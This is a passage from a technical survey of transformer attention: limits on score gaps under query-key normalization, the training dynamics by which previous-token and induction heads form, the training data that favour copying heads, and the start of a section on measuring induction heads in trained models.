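Normalizing queries and keys without learned gains limits the score gap. With d_k = 64, each query and key has length √64 = 8. Their dot product lies between −64 and 64, and dividing by 8 gives a score between −8 and 8, so the gap can't exceed 16. That is enough to put 99% of the attention on one of 1,000 positions, which takes a gap of 11.5, but not on one of a million, which takes 18.4.

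A gap of 16 requires the relevant key to point in exactly the same direction as the query and all the others to point in the opposite direction. This is possible for a head that always looks for the same feature. But an induction head has to find whichever token matches the current one, and many different keys can't all point away from each other. If a head has to tell apart M keys, each with its own matching query, the average gap can't exceed 8M/(M − 1). That is 16 for two keys, 8.9 for ten and barely more than 8 for a large vocabulary.

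| Positions | Largest weight with a gap of 16 | Largest weight with a gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 75% |
| 128,000 | 98.6% | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.3% |

The table assumes all competing positions have the same score. If their keys point in random directions instead, their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the 75% in the first row falls to about 64%. A larger head dimension raises the limit, since the highest score is √d_k. At d_k = 128, even a head with many different keys can reach a score gap of 11.3, which is enough to put nearly 99% of its attention on one position among 1,000.

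Learned gains can remove the limit. If training raises every gain from 1 to 1.52 in both queries and keys, a gap of 8 becomes 18.5. Han and colleagues note that these gains largely set the length of normalized queries and keys. But all tokens share the same gains, so a head can't use them to sharpen its attention for one token and spread it for another. QUEST, Govindarajan and colleagues' method, normalizes only the keys, so the length of each query can still control how sharp its attention is. In a small vision transformer, QUEST reached 73.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, compared with 72.6% for standard attention. Normalizing both queries and keys gave 71.6 to 72.5%, depending on how the gains were shared.

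Tao and colleagues measured how strongly 7-billion-parameter language models attended to relevant evidence hidden among distracting text. With one piece of evidence, the ratio of attention on evidence to attention on distractors was 0.238 with normalization and 0.272 without it. Their own method, which encodes the input vector's magnitude in the directions of queries and keys, reached 0.338. The lower ratio with normalization is consistent with a limit on sharpness, but the texts were at most about 600 tokens long, and at that length modest gains would produce a large enough gap between attention scores. The loss of information about magnitude is at least as likely a cause. The ratio was also averaged over all layers, including many that probably do no retrieval.

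### A falling average and a rising maximum

Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Affine-Scaled Attention* that attention scores can shrink during training. As they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, the average size of the dot products of queries and keys, taken over all layers, heads and positions, fell steadily. The researchers suggest that the model was learning to weaken the competition between tokens.

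The average score can fall while attention sharpens, because most positions are irrelevant to any given query. Suppose a head starts with scores of 1 or −1 at each of 1,000 positions. Later, the relevant position has a score of 12 and all the others have 0. The average size of the scores has fallen from 1 to 0.012, while the attention on the relevant position has risen to more than 99%. If the average included signed values, as the label on the researchers' graph suggests, it could also fall because irrelevant scores became more negative, which would widen the gap between them and the relevant score.

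The runaway scores in Kimi K2 were maxima in a minority of heads, and a few extreme values hardly affect an average over billions of query-key pairs. The two models also differed in size and training method. Bae and colleagues trained theirs to imitate a larger model, at a scale where runaway growth may never have started. Even in Kimi K2, the largest scores stayed at the threshold only temporarily and declined to a stable range after about 30% of training.

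## How two heads learn the induction circuit together

Language models learn the induction circuit early in training, even though its two heads seem useless without each other. The circuit needs a previous-token head in an early layer and an induction head in a later one. In the sequence A B C A, the previous-token head writes "preceded by A" at the position of B. Writing this information hardly lowers the loss unless a later head uses it. The induction head uses it to find B, but has nothing to match until an earlier head has written it. Each head's gradient therefore contains a factor that depends on the other head's weights, and both gradients are close to zero at the start of training.

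### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. For the large models, this was 1 to 2% of the way through training. The loss curve has a visible bump in this window and flattens steadily everywhere else.

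The researchers measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 before the window and about 0.4 after it, whatever the size of the model. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. Predictions of single tokens changed as induction heads would change them. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, predictions improved for repeated phrases such as "The Dursleys". They got worse for the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

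This evidence is correlational. Other mechanisms could have formed in the same window, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

new key_j = m · key_j + (1 − m) · key_(j−1)

Each head learns how much of the preceding token's key to mix into the current token's key, so a key contains information about the preceding token without help from an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. Building in the previous-token head's contribution therefore removed part of the delay.

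The strongest causal evidence comes from removing heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their large models, so their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models was only correlational.

The token counts are specific to these models. The small models processed about a million tokens per step, in sequences of 8,192. For those settings, Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens instead of 2.5 billion. The learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

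### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on short sequences of images to find out which parts of the circuit cause the delay. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a character of the same kind as one of the two, which the model had to label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could only find the answer in the context. It first learned to choose between the two labels present, which gives 50% accuracy, and stayed at that level for a long time. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99%.

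The researchers used a method they call clamping, in which they held chosen parts of the computation at ideal values from the first training step onward and let gradient descent train the rest. In these runs, they kept only one head active in the second layer, and the loss still dropped suddenly.

| Part supplied from the start | How the model learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
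| Attention to the previous token | A similar plateau and drop |
| Attention to the previous token and copying of its content | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying of the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The whole first layer and copying to the output | A nearly smooth curve |
| Everything needed to find the right label | A smooth curve |

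Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts have to develop together: copying the previous token in the first layer, matching in the second layer, and copying the label to the output. The model learns any one of them smoothly when the other two are in place. Earlier accounts focused on matching and treated copying to the output as easy. The three parts also respond to different features of the data. Adding more kinds of characters slowed learning for matching but not for copying to the output, while adding more labels slowed it for copying to the output but not for matching.

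A real model can spread the induction circuit across several heads in each layer. When all eight second-layer heads trained together, they all showed some induction behaviour, and three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. Several of these first-layer heads could serve the same induction head. Each second-layer head could also learn the task as the only active head in its layer, but more slowly than all eight together.

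### How the gradient finds the previous token

No term in the loss rewards attention to the previous token, so the gradient has to identify that position indirectly. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) explains how this happens in a task where every sequence has its own random table of probabilities for which token follows which. Each token depends on one earlier position, its parent, and the parents' positions are the same in all sequences. In the simplest case, a chain, the parent is the previous token. The model has to predict what follows the last token, which it can do by finding earlier occurrences of that token and averaging what came after them.

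Suppose the second layer already has a weak tendency to attend to positions where the first layer's output resembles the last token. If the first layer at position i shifts some attention to position j, the second layer will attend to i slightly more whenever the token at j equals the last token. That helps if the token at i is one that tends to follow the token at j. The benefit, up to a constant, is

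g_ij = Σ P(token s at j, token s′ at i) · P(s′ follows s) / P(s′) − 1

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens and the result is averaged over sequences.

Suppose a chain has two equally common tokens, A and B. In half of the sequences, each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.8. In the other half, that probability is 0.2, so the tokens tend to alternate. In a repeating sequence, a token matches the previous one 80% of the time, with a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and differs 20% of the time, with a ratio of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The benefit of the previous position is therefore 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.36. The table gives the benefit of each position that position 4 could attend to.

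| Attended position | Repeating sequences | Alternating sequences | Average | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (itself) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.031 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | +0.059 |
| 2 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.031 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | +0.002 |

The last column shows the gradient of each score, which is the position's benefit minus the average benefit, multiplied by its attention weight. That weight is 0.25 for every position because attention is still even. The previous position's score rises fastest by far, even though the head has no training target of its own.

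For the parent position, g_ij equals a form of mutual information, which measures how far two variables are from being independent. By the data processing inequality, information can only be lost along a chain, so no position further back can carry more information about a token than its parent does. Nichani and colleagues used this to prove that the parent's score keeps growing fastest until the parent has nearly all the attention. Tokens without a parent have no such signal, and attention from their positions stays evenly spread.

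The proof assumes that the second layer begins with a weak version of the right matching pattern and that the model copies to the output correctly from the start. The first layer's gradient is proportional to the strength of that initial pattern. Training updates only the first layer, then only the second. The researchers also trained models without these restrictions, on sequences of 20 tokens from an alphabet of 10, and the weights took on the same structure. When tokens had several parents, different heads learned different parents, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

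### From token counts to pairs

A model can improve its predictions before it has the circuit. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on chains of two or three symbols, again with a new table of probabilities for every sequence. The models went through three strategies, which give different predictions for what follows A B A B A B A:

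- With no use of the context, A and B each get 50%.
- With the frequencies of single tokens in the context, B gets about 43%, because three of the seven tokens are B.
- With the frequencies of pairs, B gets 80%. It followed A all three times, and the optimal estimate adds one imaginary observation of each symbol.

The loss fell quickly to the level of the second strategy, hardly improved for a long time, and then dropped again as the induction circuit formed. In one-layer transformers, the loss never dropped a second time. When each token depended on the two before it, a model with three heads per layer went through four stages instead of three.

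The intermediate strategy seems to delay the final one. Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that the frequencies of single tokens didn't help predict the next token. The models then learned to use pairs much faster, without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence.

A simplified model suggests why. It has one adjustable number for each distance the first layer can look back, and a matrix that determines which tokens the second layer matches. All entries start equal. The first gradient step strengthens matches between equal tokens about four times as much as matches between different ones. But in the first layer, the same step favours the current token over the previous one. If the matching is still weak, this combination amounts to counting single tokens. The previous token gets the largest weight only on the second step, once the matching matrix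 provides a useful signal. The simplified model spent much less time on the intermediate strategy than the transformers did, so it explains the direction of the error better than the length of the plateau.

On the way to the solution, the first layer favoured looking back one token and, as a side effect, three or five, but not two or four. The table for the two-token chain has the same pattern. Looking back two tokens helps in repeating sequences and does equal harm in alternating ones, while looking back three helps a little in both. The transformers also showed this pattern shortly before the second drop.

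*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) proved that the gradient is nearly zero at the intermediate strategies, which is why training plateaus there. A model using one of these strategies finds earlier occurrences of the last few tokens and counts what followed them, but it matches fewer tokens than the next token depends on. Counting single tokens is the case in which it matches none. The model's individual predictions are wrong, but the errors' contributions to the gradient cancel out on average if the model's sensitivity to its weights depends only on the matched tokens and the sequence's table of probabilities. The cancellation is exact only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. The result explains where the plateaus occur, but not how long they last or how training escapes them.

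### A slow start before the cliff

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, studied a task in which a network benefits from a partial strategy early in training. Each sequence had eight item–label pairs, with labels drawn from a set of 32, followed by a target item. A network with two attention layers and a small classifier first learned to pick one of the labels in the context at random, which raised its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. At this stage, its attention patterns still showed no clear structure. Accuracy then rose abruptly, just as the first layer began to attend to the previous token and the second to the correct label.

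Reddy reduced the circuit to three numbers. Let α be the score that the first head gives the previous token, β the strength of the second head's matching, and γ the strength with which the classifier turns a label it receives into a prediction of that label. With N pairs, the correct label's logit exceeds those of the other labels in the context by z:

y = β e^α / (e^α + N)

z = γ (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

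Changing α affects only y, which it can't do while β is zero, and y has no effect on the prediction while γ is zero. But γ can start growing alone, because attention to the whole context is enough to reveal which labels are present. With L possible labels, the initial push on γ is (L − N) / (L(2N + 1)), or 0.044 for L = 32 and N = 8. Once γ is large enough, β and α grow rapidly together and the loss drops sharply, which Reddy calls a cliff.

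The formula also predicts that this should fail when L = N. Every label then occurs in every sequence, so knowing which labels are present does not help, and the initial push is zero. With eight possible labels, only two of six runs learned the task. The other four slowly converged to a worse solution.

The partial strategy in Edelman and colleagues' study, counting single tokens, delayed the induction circuit, whereas the one in Reddy's, picking a label from the context, helped it form. A likely reason is that picking a label trains the classifier, which the final circuit reuses, while counting directs the first layer to the current token, which training then has to undo.

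### Nineteen quantities, three of which make the circuit

Reddy chose the three numbers by hand. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) started from full weight matrices and derived which quantities can change during training. Their task is again a list of N item–label pairs followed by one of the items. Items and labels are random vectors. Each item also has a random position vector, which a fixed operation turns into its label's position vector, so a head can learn to connect the two.

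The model has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output layer. Each head's queries and keys share a single combined matrix, there are no value matrices, and each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. With vectors of length 32, the model has 28,672 weights. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. All weights start at zero.
2. Each step follows the gradient averaged over all possible data.
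3. The data are equally likely after any rotation of the item and label vectors, or of the position vectors.

Under these assumptions, the weights stay in a 19-dimensional space throughout training, whatever the length of the vectors or the number of pairs. By symmetry, if neither the data nor the current weights have a special direction, the average gradient has none either. Each block of a weight matrix can then only multiply a vector by a number or, for positions, also apply the operation that links an item to its label. Training starts with weights of zero, which have no special direction, so this structure holds at every step.

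The first layer has three of the 19 quantities, which determine how strongly a token attends to tokens with the same content, to its own position, and to its partner's position. The second layer has 12, because each position now holds both its own vectors and those the first head brought there, giving four ways to compare contents and eight ways to compare positions. The output layer has four, one for each place the model can read its answer from: the final item, what the first head brought to it, the token the second head attends to, and what the first head brought to that token.

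In experiments, three of these quantities became much larger than the rest. Together they form an induction head, with the same roles as Reddy's α, β and γ. The first makes each label attend to the item before it. The second matches the final item to the item information stored at the correct label, and the third outputs that label.

Muşat and colleagues tested whether the other 16 quantities help the circuit form by training the model with only these three free to change. The three quantities and the loss followed nearly the same curves as before, though the loss dropped slightly earlier. The induction head can therefore form without changes in the other 16, at least on this task. This result is experimental, whereas the restriction to 19 dimensions is a theorem. The researchers also trained a more standard transformer, with separate query, key and value matrices and the usual residual stream.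 Its final weights had the same three dominant patterns, with some noise.

### How long the circuit takes to form

For the three-number model, Muşat and colleagues proved that γ always passes 1/2 first, followed by β and then α. The time for γ grows in proportion to N, and the times for β and α grow in proportion to N². The proof also assumes that all vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and that the question always concerns the last pair.

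The gradient equations show how training gets around the puzzle. While attention is still spread out, they are approximately

dγ/dt = (1 − γ) / N

dβ/dt = γ e^α / (2N²)

dα/dt = β · dβ/dt

As in Bietti and colleagues' task, an even average of the context contains a little of the correct answer, so γ can grow without either head. The first head's even average also contains a little of the right item at the correct label. This gives the second head something to match, but that item makes up only about 1/(2N) of the average. The second head's attention is equally diluted, so β grows at a rate proportional to 1/N². Once β is no longer zero, giving that item more weight in the first head's average lowers the loss.

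The last equation gives α ≈ β²/2, the same relation as between the score gap and the alignment in the model of Zucchet and colleagues. The same argument about the area under a bell curve then gives a plateau of about 2.5 N². For 100 pairs, a context of 201 tokens, solving the full equations gives approximately these values:

| Time | β | α | First head's attention on the right item | Second head's attention on the right label | Loss |
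|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.996 |
| 9,700 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 17,200 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 23,800 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.994 |
| 24,700 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 25% | 1% | 0.98 |
| 24,800 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 90% | 50% | 0.01 |

Muşat and colleagues count the induction head as present once all three numbers exceed 1/2, which here happens at about 17,200. At that point, both heads still attend almost evenly and the loss has hardly moved. The circuit starts to work much later, but that time also grows with N², so the choice of threshold doesn't affect the scaling.

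The quadratic growth has an exponent of 2, close to the 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured on associative recall. It also fits their suggestion that learning two attention patterns jointly raises the exponent, since each of the two diluted attention patterns in the equations above contributes one factor of N.

Clamping the first head in the equations, so that it is perfect from the start, shortens the plateau for 100 pairs from about 24,700 units to about 200. Singh and colleagues saw a much smaller effect when they supplied the first layer, probably because their sequences had only five tokens. With so few positions, an untrained head that attends evenly already gives the right one a large share of its attention.

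Language models don't follow the quadratic law, which predicts that doubling the context length quadruples the number of training steps. Under Aoyama and colleagues' formula, doubling the context length raises the number of training tokens needed by only about 30%. Since each step processes twice as many tokens, the number of steps falls by about a third. In the theory's task, a longer sequence still has only one relevant pair and one prediction to learn from, whereas a longer stretch of ordinary text contains more repetitions, and the model learns from its predictions at every position.

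### Staged and joint training

The theories disagree about which part of the circuit comes first, largely because they start from different points.

| Theory | What trains | Order | What the theory supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | One matrix per step | Output, matching, previous token | Random embeddings and value matrices that stay fixed |
| Nichani and colleagues | One layer per stage | Previous token, matching | Copying to the output and weak initial matching |
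| Edelman and colleagues | Both layers, for two steps | Matching, previous token | Copying to the output, harder data in the second step |
| Reddy | Three numbers together | Output, then both heads | The form of the circuit |
| Muşat and colleagues | Three numbers together | Output, matching, previous token | The form of the circuit, found by training all 19 quantities |

The previous-token head learns first only in Nichani and colleagues' model, where they train it first by design. It can learn at that stage because the second layer already matches weakly. In the other theories, that weak matching has to develop during training, so the previous-token head learns last. Training in stages makes proofs easier because only one part changes at a time, but it removes the feedback between the heads that makes the final rise so fast.

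Joint training can also hide the order in which the heads learn. In the example with 100 pairs, β passes 1/2 about 7,500 units before α does, yet the attention of both heads becomes sharp within about 1,000 units. Someone who looked only at attention patterns would see the two heads appear almost together, as Zucchet and colleagues did. In a language model, a previous-token head may also form earlier for other reasons, since information about the preceding token is useful beyond induction heads.

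Theorists still often treat the layers separately. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyses how the second layer of a two-layer model learns to move forwards and backtrack through a graph, and treats the first layer, which copies each token's predecessor, as already well studied. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) instead keep all the parts training together. They extend the low-dimensional description to models with more layers and heads and to tasks that require several lookups in a row. They prove that training stays in the low-dimensional space if it starts there. Their experiments suggest, but don't prove, that training from ordinary random weights moves into that space. When several circuits could solve the same task, the starting weights determined which one formed, and a small change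 to starting weights near the boundary between two outcomes could switch the result.

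## Which training data make copying heads form

A copying head forms only if looking back at the context improves on what the model can already predict. In the tasks that theorists use to study the induction circuit, the model can find the answer only in the context. In ordinary text, looking back helps less consistently. After "Mrs", a novel may repeat "Dursley" or introduce someone new, and after "neural", a model can often predict "network" without looking back.

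Suppose the current token appeared earlier in the text, followed by token B. Let r be the probability that B follows again, and p the probability that the model gives B without looking back. The loss gradient for B's logit averages p − r, so gradient descent pushes the model towards copying in proportion to r − p. The push is strong for an unfamiliar surname, where p is close to zero. It vanishes in artificial text that follows one fixed table of word-pair probabilities, because p equals r once the model has learned the table. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) notes that such text often lacks consistent repeated patterns, which prevents induction heads from emerging.

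### Bursty sequences

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) presented early evidence that the data matter as much as the architecture in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained 12-layer transformers to read eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then label a ninth image. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorize the labels or look them up in the context.

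The training data mixed two kinds of sequence. In bursty sequences, the final character and one other character each appeared three times among the first eight, so the model couldn't simply give the most common label. In the other sequences, all the characters were random. The lookup test used two new characters with arbitrary labels. Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on this test but memorized fewer labels.

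Burstiness alone was not enough for label lookup to develop. When 90% of the training sequences were bursty, lookup improved as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each character rarer. This fits the formula, since burstiness raises r, and rarity slows memorization, which keeps p low. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same data, did not learn to look up labels.

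Most transformers in Chan and colleagues' experiments learned either lookup or memorization, but some learned both when character frequencies followed Zipf's law. These models memorized the common characters and looked up new ones. Under Zipf's law, the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this law. The researchers measured only the models' answers, so their results don't show which heads did the lookup.

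### How often pairs repeat, and how reliably

Aoyama and colleagues replaced burstiness with two quantities that apply to any text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by a token that also followed an earlier occurrence. In A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four repeats are followed by the same token as before, since B follows A again and F follows E again. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and the last F is followed by nothing, so the reliability is 0.5.

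They generated text from the word-pair statistics of English web pages and imposed chosen values of both quantities on the second half of each 64-token sequence. They trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination, and fitted a curve to the attention that each model's best induction head gave the correct position. The curve reaches 0.5 at

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
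|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, but not with a frequency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.1, although 5% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. The formula suggests that this is because the push disappears once the model gives the copied token probability r. The total push is about the same in both cases at the start, when p is close to zero, because it is roughly frequency times reliability. But with a reliability of 0.1, it disappears when the probability reaches only 10%, so the output weights stay weak and pass little gradient to the attention scores.

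Copying heads seem to form in natural text at lower reliability than the boundary implies. Aoyama and colleagues suggest thresholds of 0.1 to 0.2 for frequency and 0.1 to 0.15 for reliability, based on the context lengths at which heads formed. At those frequencies, the formula gives a minimum reliability of 0.29 to 0.37. The difference may arise because all tokens in the generated text had the same reliability. In a real document, a surname may reliably follow a first name while almost anything can follow "the", so copying can help with some tokens even if the average reliability is low.

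In models trained on real web text, raising the share of 64-token passages that contained a repeated pair made induction heads stronger but did not make them appear significantly earlier. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction head formed.

Other properties of the text mattered mainly near the boundary. In another experiment with artificial languages, a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 produced induction heads in only one language. In that language, token frequencies followed Zipf's law, tokens fell into categories with similar successors, and each token influenced the next. When both quantities were 0.9, the categories and the shape of the frequency distribution made no difference. But no induction heads formed if tokens did not influence their successors, even though copying would have predicted most of the repeats. Some of these models showed partial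 copying on other measures, so they may have copied in a way that the attention measure misses.

### Tracing a head to its training samples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, started from heads in language models and searched the training data for the samples that had shaped them. They used influence functions, which estimate how a measurement on a model would change if one training sample counted slightly more. For a sample z, the estimate is

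influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here L(z) is the loss on the sample z, and f is a test score for the head, such as how much an induction head adds to the correct token's logit on repeated random tokens. Both gradients are taken only over the head's own weights. Training on z moves the weights along −∇L(z), and moving them along ∇f raises the score, so the influence is positive when the two directions align. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its inverse reduces the contribution of directions in which the loss curves steeply. The method does not measure indirect effects, such as when a sample helps the induction head by strengthening a previous-token head.

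Chen and colleagues scored every training sample from the period in which the heads formed, in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The smallest model had about a million such samples. The top 10% accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Many of these were highly repetitive, such as XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX, program code, database rows, and the meaningless string "Aczg" repeated many times. Such text combines a high r with a low p, because general knowledge of English doesn't predict the string but an earlier copy does.

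Influence scores are only estimates, so the researchers tested them by retraining the models. Removing influential samples, at most about 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, while duplicating those samples made the heads form faster. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. Adding samples matched for repeated pairs and triples helped less than adding the influential ones, so the method detects more than simple repetition. With either intervention, the heads eventually reached similar strength, which suggests that these samples affect how fast a head forms more than whether it forms.

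Although the heads appeared suddenly, influential samples were spread evenly over the training steps. Shuffled text should produce an even spread, since every hundred steps contain a similar mix of documents, but the result still counts against the idea that an unusual batch triggered the change. Influential samples from earlier or later steps also worked when the researchers moved them to steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the smallest model's head was forming.

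In another run, the researchers ignored the gradients from a random 95% of the samples in this period, and the induction score still rose noticeably. They conclude that the head develops through steady accumulation until it crosses a threshold. This conclusion agrees with the plateau model of Zucchet and colleagues.

However, the masking experiment is weak evidence that the number of tokens determines the pace of learning. The gradient from a random twentieth of a batch is the same on average as the gradient from the whole batch, but noisier. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences, so masking left about 51 at each step. If progress depended only on the number of tokens, it should have become 20 times slower. Under Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form, a batch 20 times smaller requires only about three times as many steps. The experiment does show that no particular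 set of samples is indispensable.

Chen and colleagues also used a language model to turn the 2,000 most influential samples from the smallest model into about 900 patterns, and then to turn those patterns into programs that generate new text. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10 to 16% across the four models. The 160-million-parameter model's score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, but only to 0.521 when the patterns came from its own influential samples. For models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the researchers listed influential samples, which included repeated templates, tables and word lists. They did not retrain these larger models, so the causal evidence only covers models with up to 160 million parameters.

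The same changes to the data also affected in-context learning, measured much as Olsson and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues interpret this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they acknowledge that other factors could be involved. Changing the training data can affect many parts of a model at once, and this measure of in-context learning mostly reflects copying.

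### Training without credit for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether other in-context abilities depend on the sudden formation of induction heads. Its training method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the loss if it completes a pair that has already occurred in the context, though the model still reads that token. In the main experiment, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 41.7 billion tokens, of which the loss ignored 31.7%.

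HAPAX greatly reduced copying. By the end of training, accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than in an ordinary model. The smaller number of tokens in the loss can't explain this drop. At step 5,000, accuracy was 93.7% with ordinary training, 93.5% when the loss ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens as in HAPAX, and 13.3% with HAPAX.

The researchers then gave both models tasks with five worked examples in the prompt. In 34 "abstractive" tasks, the model had to generate an answer instead of copying it, for example by naming a country's capital after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples. A second version of the test left it out of the examples.

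| Measure | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with more than 80% of attention on the correct position | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Choosing the first of five listed words | 95.6% | 17.1% |
| Average of 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, correct answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Judging the sentiment of a sentence | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| The same, correct answer excluded from the examples | 2.7% | 36.8% |

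Şahin and colleagues conclude that abstractive abilities can develop without the usual sudden rise of induction heads. The two models' nearly equal averages of 20.6% and 19.5% support this, but their results differed widely on some tasks. HAPAX did better than the other model on grammatical tasks such as forming plurals and past tenses, and much worse on classifying sentences. Both models scored below 13% on every translation task.

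The higher score with the correct answer excluded is harder to interpret, because HAPAX discourages copying as well as removing the incentive for it. When the current token has occurred before, the loss counts the next token only if it has not followed the current token earlier. At these positions r is zero, so the gradient pushes the model away from copying. This probably explains why six of the ten heads that matched tokens most strongly made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. A model trained not to repeat earlier labels also has an advantage on a test in which every label in the examples is wrong.

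On this measure of in-context learning, the ordinary model showed the usual sudden improvement and the HAPAX model did not. When the measure included only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement either, and the two models did not differ significantly. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to come mostly from copying.

Some matching survived, perhaps because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a split word. To test this, Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with such heads from a partly trained model and patched it into an untrained one. The highest matching score among later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, even though those heads still had random weights. HAPAX therefore shows what happens when induction heads are few and weak, but not when they are absent. The main results come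 from one random seed per method, though two more seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

### Carrying the circuit into a second training stage

If an early induction circuit is useful in itself, a model that already has one should learn new text faster. Fittschen and colleagues trained 127-million-parameter models in two stages. Between the stages, they replaced the tokenizer, the embeddings and the output layer, so only the attention and perceptron layers carried over. The second stage always used English. After 10 million words of English in that stage, the best models had lower perplexity than models that started from random weights, by 45% if they were first trained on English, 35% if on German and 37% if on Turkish.

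A first training stage on part-of-speech tags, such as "noun" and "verb", lowered perplexity by 20% and produced induction heads, so these heads can form from sequences without any words. A first stage on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close, lowered perplexity by 11% but produced no induction heads during that stage. Shuffle-Dyck has long-distance structure, but what followed a bracket last time probably does little to predict what will follow it next.

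The researchers tested whether the circuit caused the advantage by copying parts of a model trained on 100 million words of English into a randomly initialized one. They then measured how much of the full model's advantage remained after 30 million words of second-stage training.

| Parts added to the random model | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |
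| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer only | 14% |
| The six circuit heads without the first layer | 15% |
| A circuit built by hand | 102% |

The reverse test replaced the circuit's weights with new random ones and kept the rest of the trained model. Only 6% of the advantage remained. The circuit heads need the first layer because its perceptrons supply the constant signal that lets a previous-token head select by position. The hand-built circuit is the most informative case because it contains no copied weights, and so no information about particular words. Its result shows that the circuit's function is enough to produce the early advantage.

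The pretrained model's advantage was largest before the randomly initialized model had induction heads, and it shrank as that model formed them, between about 15 and 30 million words. After 300 million words, English pretraining gave an advantage of about 1%, which is within the variation between seeds, while Shuffle-Dyck kept an advantage of 3%. But pretraining on only a million words of English, German or Turkish made perplexity 24 to 51% higher after 10 or 30 million words of the second stage.

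Fittschen and colleagues tested the copied and hand-built circuits in only one architecture and with only one length for the second stage. In larger models, the savings are likely to be small compared with total training, because induction heads already form very early in those models.

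## How to read a learned route from a trained model

Copying heads aren't labeled in a trained model's weights, so researchers identify them by measuring where heads attend, what they write, or which other heads their weights connect them to. Each measurement covers only part of the route from an earlier token to a prediction.

### Attention on repeated random tokens

The usual test for induction heads starts with a block of random tokens followed by an exact copy. For each token A in the copy, researchers record the head's attention weight on the token B that followed A in the original block. The average of these weights is the prefix-matching score. The table shows the calculation for the block K M P R and a made-up head.

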